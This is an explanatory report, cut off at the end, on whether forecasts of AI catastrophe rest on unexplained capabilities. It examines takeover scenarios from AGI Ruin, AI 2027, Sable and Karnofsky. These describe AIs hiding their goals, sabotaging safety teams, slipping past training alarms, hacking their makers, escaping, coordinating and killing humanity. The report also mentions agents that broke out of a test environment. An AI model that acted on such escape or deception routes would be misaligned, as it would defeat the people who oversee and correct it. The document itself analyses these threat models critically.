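# Do AI catastrophe forecasts rest on unexplained capabilities, and will unforeseen obstacles overturn them?

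## What do the critics say, and which forecasts are they answering?

For decades, some researchers and philosophers have forecast that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. This report calls any such claim a catastrophe forecast, with or without a probability or date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated theirs as a conditional in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a paper that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Other forecasts give only a probability. In a large survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median AI researcher put the chance of such an outcome at 5 to 10 per cent, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing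 pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

Critics of these forecasts usually make two of their many arguments together. The missing-path objection is that a forecast is weak if the forecaster assumes a capability without saying how it would arise or how an AI would use it. The unforeseen-obstacles argument is that difficulties and corrections not yet known will overturn present forecasts. Critics direct both arguments at a chain of reasoning that most of the forecasters share.

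### The case for catastrophe

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set that reasoning out in five stages, which reduce to four steps:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
2. The superintelligence pursues goals.
3. The goals are misaligned, which is to say that its makers did not intend them.
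4. The superintelligence prevails over the people who try to stop it.

The first step comes mainly from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could set off an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Steady progress by human engineers might also lead to superintelligence, but recursion is why many forecasters expect the last stretch to go quickly and to carry AI far past human ability.

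Pursuing a goal, in the sense of the second step, means choosing actions over time that bring about some result. This doesn't require consciousness, although Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the academic literature ties loss of control to machine sentience or self-awareness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the case its standard form, added that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate goals. An AI that ceases to exist, runs short of resources, or has its goals rewritten will probably fail at whatever it was doing. It therefore has a reason to prevent all three, and to resist engineers who discover a mistake and try to turn it off.

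Misalignment arises because people find it hard to specify what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. In Bostrom's example, a stationery company instructs a superintelligence to maximise the production of paper clips, and without any malice it converts all available matter, including people, into paper clips and the means of making them. *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (O'Connell, 2026) retells this example and calls it deliberately absurd. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI does not care about people at all and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

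On this view, the fourth step follows from the size of the gap. A superintelligence would out-plan and out-persuade its opponents, find unknown flaws in their computer systems, and prepare for attempts to shut it down.

Since each step presupposes the ones before it, the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catastrophe by this route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

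If we arbitrarily set each of the four factors to 0.8, their product is about 0.41. If a critic then persuades us that the last factor is 0.1 and the other three stay the same, the product drops to about 0.05. A critic therefore doesn't need to dispute every factor.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish this case from the danger that people will misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen. In cases of misuse, a person supplies the intention and some of the means, so much of the critics' argument about unexplained capabilities does not apply.

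### The critics

The best-known critics object for different reasons. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions rather than one scale, and that thinking alone cannot replace slow experiments on the world. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that the catastrophe scenarios depend on confusing intelligence with a will to dominate, and that people can choose not to build a machine that threatens them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that the language models behind today's chatbots will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers will build safety into the systems that replace these models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will adapt as it spreads.

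Kelly mostly objects that the forecasters have left something out, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on what will happen before any catastrophe could occur. Stating the two arguments separately makes them easier to assess.

### The missing-path objection

1. A forecast is only as strong as the support for the steps it depends on.
2. A catastrophe forecast depends on an AI's having whatever capabilities it takes to become superintelligent and to defeat human resistance.
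3. The forecaster does not say how an AI would acquire or use those capabilities.
4. Therefore the forecast is weak.

The objection applies to the first and last steps of the case for catastrophe, because those steps assume that an AI is capable. The middle steps concern its goals. Someone could accept everything Bostrom wrote about goals and still ask how the AI became so capable, or what exactly it did to win. A critic can also question just one of these two steps. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur interviewed by Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, has suggested that something like artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability) may already exist, yet he calls extinction a "made-up risk".

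Blake Richards and three co-authors challenged the last step in 2023, arguing that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues reply with Bostrom's definition, on which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Those domains include planning, persuasion and hacking, so they argue that it would probably find ways to make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, break into weapons facilities and hide copies of itself. This kind of reply annoys critics, who can answer that a definition doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a thing, or how far superior hacking skill would get it against a given set of defences. Still, human traders, propagandists and hackers already do everything on the list except copy themselves, so the methods are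 real, but how much a superintelligence could achieve with them remains open.

The best evidence on the literature as a whole comes from Bareis and colleagues, who read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found almost no discussion of the material, institutional and economic conditions that an out-of-control AI would presuppose, and most authors took the growth of capability as a given. This supports premise 3 for a large body of academic writing, but less well for the forecasts that people actually argue about. The search, done in September 2024, covered only papers indexed in two scholarly databases, and the reviewers themselves note that books and blogs dominate this debate. The reviewers also openly oppose what they call speculative futures.

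Critics who say what is missing often mention bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of a whole process however fast the other steps become. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper is one of the few exceptions among the 81, argues that resource constraints and the laws of physics will slow any path to better AI. Critics also often mention practical knowledge, which people gain by doing, observing and experimenting, and much of which nobody has written down. If an AI needs a lot of this knowledge, thinking fast will not be enough to get it from step 1 to step 4.

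In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey hostile to the sceptics, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect many versions of the objection that no clear path leads from present systems to general intelligence. They reply that this may be true, and that safety researchers will need all the time it gives them. This is reasonable advice about preparation, but it doesn't answer the objection. The critics were asking how likely catastrophe is, and precaution can be justified even if catastrophe is quite unlikely.

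### The unforeseen-obstacles argument

1. A catastrophe forecast projects present knowledge across years of technical and social change.
2. Over such a stretch people meet practical difficulties that nobody foresaw, and they correct their course when they meet them.
3. These difficulties and corrections will be large enough to prevent the outcome forecast.
4. Therefore events will overturn present forecasts.

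The first premise best fits forecasts that give a date, because these often extend a measured trend. One such measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. If the horizon has been doubling at a regular pace, the forecaster assumes it will keep doubling and calculates the year in which AI could do research unaided that takes skilled humans months. The critic expects something to interrupt the doubling, or to make it matter less than it seemed to, but doesn't claim to know what.

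The argument should account for people correcting problems as well as for unforeseen obstacles. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2019 interview that AI systems will probably fail in small ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will presumably learn from the small failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who quote him, object that no one knows how fast AI will advance or how a system might fail.

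Some critics point to specific ways of preventing a catastrophe. Pinker's advice to anyone worried about a "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. (He has since warned of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues treat such opportunities as checkpoints and examine each separately. They think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly useless. They find the earlier decision not to build one more promising but doubtful, because rival companies would have to recognise the danger and agree to stop. When an open letter asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory complied. The unforeseen-obstacles argument goes further than the checkpoint argument and is harder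 to test, because its proponents count on obstacles they cannot describe, and no one can check whether those would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on premise 3, which requires the surprises to be both large and helpful.

### Why the arguments are independent

If the missing-path objection succeeds, it shows that a forecaster has given us little reason to believe the forecast, though the forecast could still come true. The unforeseen-obstacles argument, by contrast, is itself a prediction, and it applies equally to well-supported and poorly supported forecasts.

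The history of aviation illustrates how a detailed forecast can fail and one with no known mechanism can come true. An engineer in 1930 could have explained in detail how airships would come to carry most passengers across the Atlantic, including the routes, engines and mooring masts, and would have been proved wrong within a decade. Someone who said in 1890 that people would one day cross the ocean by air would have been right, even with no idea what kind of craft they would use.

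A critic can still use the first argument to support the second, since a step that nobody has worked out is a likely place for an unforeseen obstacle. Together, the arguments also put the forecaster in an awkward position, because spelling out the path answers the first, but each added detail is one more thing that could go wrong, at least in that particular scenario.

### The dispute of September 2026

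Public interest in the risk of human extinction from AI had faded by March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) appeared. It returned in early September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, both leading AI companies. He posted a warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of preventing misalignment), publicly agreed and gave his own estimate of the risk, above 10 per cent within a decade.

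As Prospect complained, none of this was new. Better-known people had resigned with similar warnings, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023. Noahpinion admits not knowing why Coxon's post spread so much further, but suggests that AI's recent solution of a famous mathematical problem or the Hugging Face attack may have helped. In that attack, in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment, coordinated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* also describes a summer of mounting incidents, with Coxon's announcement as the tipping point.

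Coxon's warning is a good example of what the critics object to. He wrote of coming systems that can "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". In support, he pointed to the progress that everyone had witnessed in each of these domains, which is evidence of a trend but doesn't explain how AI would reach those capabilities. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, both he and Hubinger said that current models pose no threat of extinction. Coxon's forecast therefore depends on machines that do not yet exist, and on the AI-driven self-improvement that he expects to produce them.

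On 20 September the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts on the subject, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and repeated his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", starting with the one about paper clips. Alexander replied point by point in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, beginning with whether intelligence is something that can keep increasing.

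Much of that month's commentary was about the forecasters themselves or the harm their warnings might do. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport called Anthropic's staff "far too weird" to act reasonably. Jack Stilgoe of University College London wrote that regulating for "a future fantasy" neglects the technology already in use. Such claims may matter for deciding whom to trust and what to regulate first, but an eccentric or self-interested person can still correctly describe how a catastrophe could happen, and a forecast can be correct even if it draws attention away from present harms.

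## Which capabilities do the best-known scenarios assume?

Coxon did not explain how an AI would take over, but other forecasters have tried to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example, from 2022, is one paragraph long. In an essay that year, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. Two longer stories appeared in 2025, the "race" ending of the online scenario *AI 2027* and the account of an AI called Sable in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In each case the AI is hostile or becomes so, which leaves the question of what it must be able to do to win.

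### Yudkowsky's nanotechnology example

The example appears in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. It has five steps:

1. An AI with very high "cognitive powers" gets access to the internet.
2. It designs some DNA sequences and emails them to companies that make proteins to order.
3. It bribes or persuades someone, who has no idea that an AI is involved, to mix the proteins.
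4. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds more advanced machinery.
5. The machinery makes tiny self-copying devices that spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

Ordinary fraudsters could manage steps 1 and 3. The hard part is the design work in step 2, because the AI has to predict how molecules that nobody has made will behave, with few or no experiments. Yudkowsky accepts that no one could make a million failed attempts at nanotechnology. An AI could therefore succeed only if its abilities extended far beyond what it had practised in training.

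He gives several reasons to think that they would. He says earlier analysis of what nanotechnology could physically do is enough to support the example. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely did it. Another DeepMind program, AlphaZero, overtook all human knowledge of the game of Go after about a day of playing against itself, so Yudkowsky sees no reason for AI to stop at human ability or to learn at human speed. He also argues from information theory that an ideal reasoner might need very little evidence. The answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve the possibilities, but twenty answers could still pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰).

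These reasons are weaker than they look. Predicting the shape of a protein is an easier task than designing several that assemble themselves into a factory. AlphaZero knew the complete rules of Go and could generate as many games as it needed, whereas someone has to make observations of new molecules in a laboratory or simulate them accurately. (Whether such nanotechnology is feasible at all is a matter for a later section.)

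Yudkowsky calls the example a "lower-bound model", meaning that a sufficiently powerful AI could do at least this much. He doesn't say how the AI became so powerful or how long the design would take. The word "sufficiently" also makes the claim hard to refute, because if an AI tried and failed, we could always conclude that it wasn't powerful enough. Elsewhere in the list, he also suggests that an AI might build a smarter successor on computers it had hacked, or manipulate people through any two-way channel of communication.

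### The race ending of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) give much more detail in *AI 2027*. In the PDF version, they say they wrote it because very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. They worked forward from the present, one period at a time, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

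"AI 2027" follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2026 the company uses its model Agent-1 to speed up its own research. By March 2027, it is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which is a better programmer than any human. Agent-4 arrives in September and is better than any human at AI research. It is also misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check it.

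OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose real purpose is to protect Agent-4 and help it gain power.

Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to officials. In 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing much the same about America. Both countries set up special economic zones in which robots build more robots. The two AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them both with a single successor, which secretly serves their goals. In 2030 this successor finds people in its way and kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

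The capability that drives the plot is research speed, which the authors express as a multiplier. If the multiplier is 10, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Better algorithms account for only about half of normal progress in AI, and the other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up progress as a whole by much less:

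½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

The forecast gives this as "about 5x". It estimates the time between one milestone and the next by starting with how long human researchers would take alone, then shortening that by the speed-up expected from AI.

AI 2027 accounts for bottlenecks. In its scenario for September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed. Together they can do as much thinking as 15 million people, but research goes only 50 times faster because the copies have to wait for computing power to run experiments. The scenario also includes diminishing returns, which faster research reaches sooner. If human researchers would run out of improvements in five to ten years, research going 100 times faster would run out in 18 to 37 days.

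As evidence, AI 2027 cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. This time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80 per cent reliability. This is good evidence about coding, but AI 2027 describes the time horizon needed to replace the best engineers as highly uncertain.

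AI 2027 assumes surprisingly modest powers of persuasion. Agent-5 wins by ordinary lobbying and office politics, and AI 2027 claims that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at these things as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable when the committee already wants to continue, but less so when two rival militaries each hand over control of their weapons on the advice of an AI.

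They base their forecast of the robot economy on comparisons. The United States converted its factories to war production in the Second World War, and a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. They conclude that an economy of robots could double in about a year, and later much faster, since plants and insects can double in weeks. They acknowledge that this is hard to predict. But a car factory does not make its own steel, chips or machine tools, so that comparison covers only one stage of a long supply chain.

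AI 2027 also says that its forecast is much less well grounded after 2026, that the progress it describes for 2027 could go about five times slower or faster, and that there is no agreement on what goals such AIs would have. The outcome also depends heavily on human decisions. In the alternative "slowdown" ending, which starts from the same capabilities, the committee votes the other way and humans stay in control.

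### Sable

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, a new model built by a fictional company called Galvanic. The video channel AI in Context made a 40-minute film about the book, and its document *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the main passages and compares the film with the original.

Galvanic sets Sable to work on a collection of mathematical problems, using 200,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI models, for 16 hours. Sable mostly reasons in vectors, lists of 16,384 numbers that take the place of words, and it produces a hundred of them per second on each chip:

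100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need at least 14,000 years to get through them.

During these hours Sable develops a new way of thinking, and an alarm that worked on earlier models fails to go off. Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so while solving some of the problems it repeats the thoughts it wants the training to strengthen in its future versions. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, but holds back because a proof would attract attention.

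Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic's systems and replace a smaller model with one that suits them. Sable builds an obedient version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a global pandemic then comes in several waves. In the final chapter, a superintelligence has pushed its technology close to the limits of physics.

Much of this depends on a "parallel scaling law" that Galvanic's scientists discover, which lets Sable think better the more machines it runs on. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the result to 200,000 brains that share memories, rather than 200,000 people who have to talk to one another. Without the scaling law, the trillion vectors would be the combined output of many separate thinkers, which is not equivalent to the work of one thinker 200,000 times as clever.

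Some of Sable's other abilities have better support. In 2024, researchers were beginning to find that an AI could do more if it reasoned in vectors, and in an experiment that year Anthropic's model Claude tried something a little like Sable's trick with its own training. The only support offered for parallel scaling is the general point that companies train each new AI with untried methods and can't tell in advance what it will be able to do, which is a reason to expect surprises but not to expect parallel scaling in particular.

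AI in Context changed these details to make Sable more like current models, so in the film it reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly. The channel's writers conclude that more powerful versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. They may be right, but reasoning in words makes it harder for Sable to keep its secret. In the book, the alarm fails when Sable's thoughts drift into something like a foreign language. Agent-4 also thinks in vectors, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if AIs still thought in mostly honest English.

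### Karnofsky's human-level AIs

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, thinks AIs could be dangerous without being superintelligent. He asks what would happen if AIs could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer and "for some weird reason" all worked together to overthrow humanity. Their advantage would come from how many of them there were.

Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. Its makers could then reuse the same computing power to run copies:

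10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each, equivalent to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and if we substitute only her figure, the number of copies falls to about 30 million. He points out that using her central estimates throughout would give more copies than his, though the AI would arrive later.

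The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions of them. As long as people could still switch off their servers, the AIs would mostly behave and wait. Meanwhile they would look for a safe base. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and have them rent property and servers. Or they might exploit security holes to appear to be doing their jobs while using a company's computers for their own purposes. From such a base they could make money, develop weapons and break into computer systems around the world, until AIs everywhere joined the attack.

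Karnofsky argues that deliberately keeping the number of AIs small would leave a great deal of unused computing power for the first AI that escaped. That AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find a few allies and grow from there.

None of the individual skills goes beyond what people already do. The big assumption is that the AIs can coordinate, and Karnofsky says little about how, beyond suggesting in a footnote that they could email each other. He calls his account of how they would avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative", but thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way. In another footnote he says he wrote up an example but cut it because it wasn't good enough. It is also debatable whether his scenario avoids assuming superintelligence, because hundreds of millions of tireless scientists who share one aim might together count as a superintelligence,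 even if each has only human ability.

| Scenario | What the AI does | What it must be able to do | Why the authors expect this | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | Orders proteins, gets someone to mix them, and kills everyone with self-copying machines | Design working nanotechnology with few or no experiments; deceive one person | Analysis of physical limits; AlphaFold 2; AlphaZero | How the AI became so powerful; how long the design takes |
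| *AI 2027* | Automates AI research, wins officials' trust, builds a robot economy, and kills people with biological weapons | Speed up research 50-fold; hide its goals; lobby; manage industry | Trend in time horizons; wartime production; car factories | Pace after 2026; the AI's goals; human decisions |
| Sable | Escapes notice in training, spreads, and reaches superintelligence after a pandemic | Think as one mind across 200,000 chips; influence its own training; hack; do biomedical research | Research from 2024; the unpredictability of new training methods | Whether anything like parallel scaling will exist |
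| Karnofsky | Multiplies, finds a safe base, gathers resources, and attacks | Do any remote job at human level; coordinate with other AIs; hack; recruit people | Cost of running a trained model; poor computer security | Why AIs would unite; how they would avoid shutdown |

### Too few characters and too simple a plot

The journalist Timothy B. Lee compares such stories to films in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Lee, 2024). In the film *The Imitation Game*, Alan Turing and about six mathematicians break the German codes after a sudden insight in a bar. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, and they improved their methods over months. Lee thinks AI scenarios simplify the future in the same way. He wrote before *AI 2027* and the story of Sable appeared, and criticized Bostrom, Karnofsky and the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks.

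Lee also objects to the idea that everything changes at the moment an AI begins to improve itself. He argues that self-improvement had already begun without any such moment. Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 describes more than 30 uses of earlier Llama models to filter or generate training data. Yet the number of people credited rose from around 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. AI was doing more of the work, but the work was growing faster than AI could take it over. A reader commented on the article that self-improvement becomes the main force only once AI has removed the last few human bottlenecks. If so, Meta's growing staff shows only that AI had not yet reached that stage.

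Lee also objects that the stories have only one superintelligence. A person playing alone would lose to the best chess program, but she would have a much fairer match with a chess program of her own. AI companies have good commercial reasons to give millions of customers their own copies, so anyone under attack by an AI could ask another AI for help. Karnofsky replies to this kind of objection that a balance of power won't help if the AIs side with one another rather than with us. So they disagree about whether many copies of an AI would act as separate assistants or as one side in a war. Lee expects separate assistants, because he thinks customers will want AIs that handle short-term tactics and leave the larger decisions to people.

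Lee's criticism fits *AGI Ruin* best, since that plot has one AI and one person it deceives. *AI 2027* has more actors, including spies, a whistleblower, a President and a rival superpower, and the multiplier rises in several stages rather than at one turning point. But OpenBrain dominates the American industry, and the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has since written another, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The new scenario gives OpenBrain two strong rivals, each one month behind, on the grounds that several companies were competing for the lead by the start of 2026. This partly concedes Lee's point. Extra companies make it harder for a single AI to win, but they also add competition and more chances for someone to build a dangerous system, so we can't tell from the number of actors alone whether a more realistic plot would end better.

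Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they kept to one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic". One reviewer of the book complained that too many new things happen to Sable at once. It realises for the first time that it wants new skills, sees that it can change itself to get them, finds a way around its training and develops a private language, all thanks to a technical breakthrough that doesn't exist. A defender of the book answered that much of this isn't new, because existing models will suggest such plans if asked. The reviewer replied that producing an idea on request is very different from having it unprompted during training and acting on it. The reviewer seems right, and AI in Context, which is sympathetic to the book, also says that today's models lack several of Sable's abilities.

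### Illustrations or predictions?

Forecasters often answer such criticism by saying that the stories are only illustrations, and some of them are. On the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the Sable story "isn't a prediction" and warn readers not to fix on one narrative. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they add that every detail is another way for the story to be wrong, and that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one. They also made Sable's rise slower than they thought necessary. According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped straight to superintelligence, but readers would have found this less plausible.

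They make a stronger claim for the last chapter, which they describe in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* as their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They don't insist on the particular technologies, but they think it fairly safe to say that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits. Their account of how powerful Sable eventually becomes is therefore closer to a forecast than the story of how it wins, which is an illustration.

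Kokotajlo and colleagues cannot use this defence, because they give their goal as "predictive accuracy" and present the scenario as their best guess, though one of many possible futures. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, is therefore entitled to treat the race ending as a forecast. He then mentions 2027 as the authors' most likely year, which could mislead his readers, since that was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence. The extermination comes in mid-2030, as the passage he quotes at the top of his essay makes clear. (How well the scenario's earlier predictions have held up is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

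Another common defence is that a superintelligence would find a better plan than any human could, so flaws in a human's plan prove little. Yudkowsky comes closest to this when he calls his nanotechnology example a lower bound on what an AI could do. But that is still a claim about capabilities, and if the nanotechnology turned out to be impossible, he would need another example to support it. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to guessing the moves of a much better chess player, but they guess anyway, because they think a story that just said the AI finds a way to win would lose much of its value. Karnofsky has the weakest claim to this defence, because the AIs in his scenario are no smarter than humans. The next section covers whether forecasters need to name a path at all.

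### The kinds of capability

Research speed matters most in *AI 2027*, where it takes an AI from good programmer to superintelligence in nine months. Karnofsky's AIs also research how to run more copies of themselves, and Sable does thousands of years' worth of thinking in less than a day. The example in *AGI Ruin* begins after this stage. Research speed is the only assumed capability with a measured trend behind it, and that trend covers only coding.

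The hacking is less exotic. Sable breaks into its maker's systems, and Karnofsky's AIs look for security holes of a kind he thinks reasonably competent people find all the time. Agent-4 hardly needs to hack anyone because OpenBrain has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

The persuasion in these scenarios ranges from one bribe in *AGI Ruin* to the capture of two governments in *AI 2027*. None of the scenarios requires an AI that can talk anyone into anything, but all except the nanotechnology example require the AI to hide its intentions for months or years from people who have reason to be suspicious.

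New physical technology is a much larger assumption. Yudkowsky's scenario requires molecular machines that work almost on the first attempt, and the other authors' scenarios require new weapons or robots. An AI would have to correctly predict how matter behaves, as well as people and computers. The authors support this assumption mainly with physical limits and analogies.

Finally, an AI that kills everyone has to run an economy without people, or its power stations and chip factories will stop. Yudkowsky's tiny machines avoid the problem by living on sunlight and air. Karnofsky mentions factories and robots but doesn't say how they would replace the human supply chain. Agent-5 and its successor spend about two years building a robot economy, with human workers following their instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, before they can do without people.

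## Must a forecaster say how the catastrophe would happen?

Some forecasters decline to say how the catastrophe would happen, and they usually defend this with a comparison to chess. A reader told Hanania, a political commentator who had doubted that an AI could scheme its way to world domination, that we can predict that Magnus Carlsen, the world's best player, will win even though we can't say which moves he will use. According to titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the AI safety educator Robert Miles has made a similar comparison and concluded that there is little point in detailing how humanity would lose.

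Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why you can be sure that a chess program will win without knowing what moves it will make. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by copying those moves. So a program much better than you must make some moves you don't expect. As the program gets stronger, you become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

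Imagine a second program that picks its moves at random, using exactly the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's moves. Your predictions for any single turn would be the same for both programs. But a surprising move from the random program is probably a blunder, whereas a surprising move from Deep Blue probably means you have missed something. You expect Deep Blue to win because you know how it chooses its moves, even though you can't predict exactly which ones it will make.

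This refutes the crudest form of the missing-path objection, the claim that a forecast is worthless unless it explains how the outcome would happen. But a forecast about AI might still be much less reliable than one about Carlsen, because we know a lot about chess besides which player is better.

### What makes the chess prediction sound

Four facts do most of the work:

- The rules are fixed, and both players know them.
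- The engine plays to win.
- Ratings measure the gap in skill.
- The engine has played a great many games.

In chess, both players can see the whole board and list every legal move. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, contrasts this with a battlefield, where generals never know everything and events almost always upset their plans. An AI in conflict with humanity would have to obey the laws of physics, but nobody knows everything those laws permit, and no rule would stop either side from bribing people on the other. It isn't obvious which side these differences from chess would favour. According to the review, even a brilliant planner would keep meeting surprises. But titotal, who rejects the chess reply, thinks secret information, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side.

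Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, because they built it to. A forecaster has to infer what a future AI will try to do, usually from Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If he is right, its interests will conflict with ours. Two chess players can't both win, but people with conflicting interests often bargain, trade or leave each other alone. So the forecaster must also argue that the AI would do better by killing or disempowering us than by making deals with us.

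Chess players measure skill with the Elo system, which converts a difference in ratings into an expected score (roughly the chance of winning, if we ignore draws). The blogger titotal has a rating of about 1,100, and the engine Stockfish 14 has one of about 3,549, so titotal's expected score is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((3549 − 1100) ÷ 400)) ≈ 1 in 1.3 million

The formula is crude when the gap is this wide, but it summarises the results of real games. Nobody has a rating for humanity, or for an AI trying to overthrow it, and it is unclear which gap we should measure. *Understanding AI* expects rival companies to catch up with any leading AI within months, so its opponents would be people advised by the second-best AI. This would narrow the gap if the second-best AI was on our side. *Windows on Theory*, a computer science blog, notes that people have become unnecessary in chess, since software on an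 ordinary laptop plays far better than the best of them. If war or politics went the same way, people would contribute very little, and the outcome would depend on whether we could trust the AI advising us.

A player can also be far stronger overall and still have weaknesses. Stockfish misjudges some fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. According to a discussion under *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, fixing this has not been worth the extra complexity, and people can also solve some puzzles that engines cannot, with forced solutions a couple of hundred moves long. Stockfish still beats everyone, so a critic who lists things that AI does badly should show that they would matter in the contest.

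The biggest difference is that chess has a long record of results, while a conflict between an AI and humanity has none. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that five chess bots have played more than a million games on the website Lichess. Forecasters sometimes rely on historical comparisons instead. One of Hanania's readers compared AI to the Europeans who arrived in the Americas, but the reader's own example was smallpox, which killed most of its victims without anyone having to outwit them. That example is a reason to fear engineered diseases, but it is little evidence of what an AI could achieve through intelligence alone.

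### Starting without a queen

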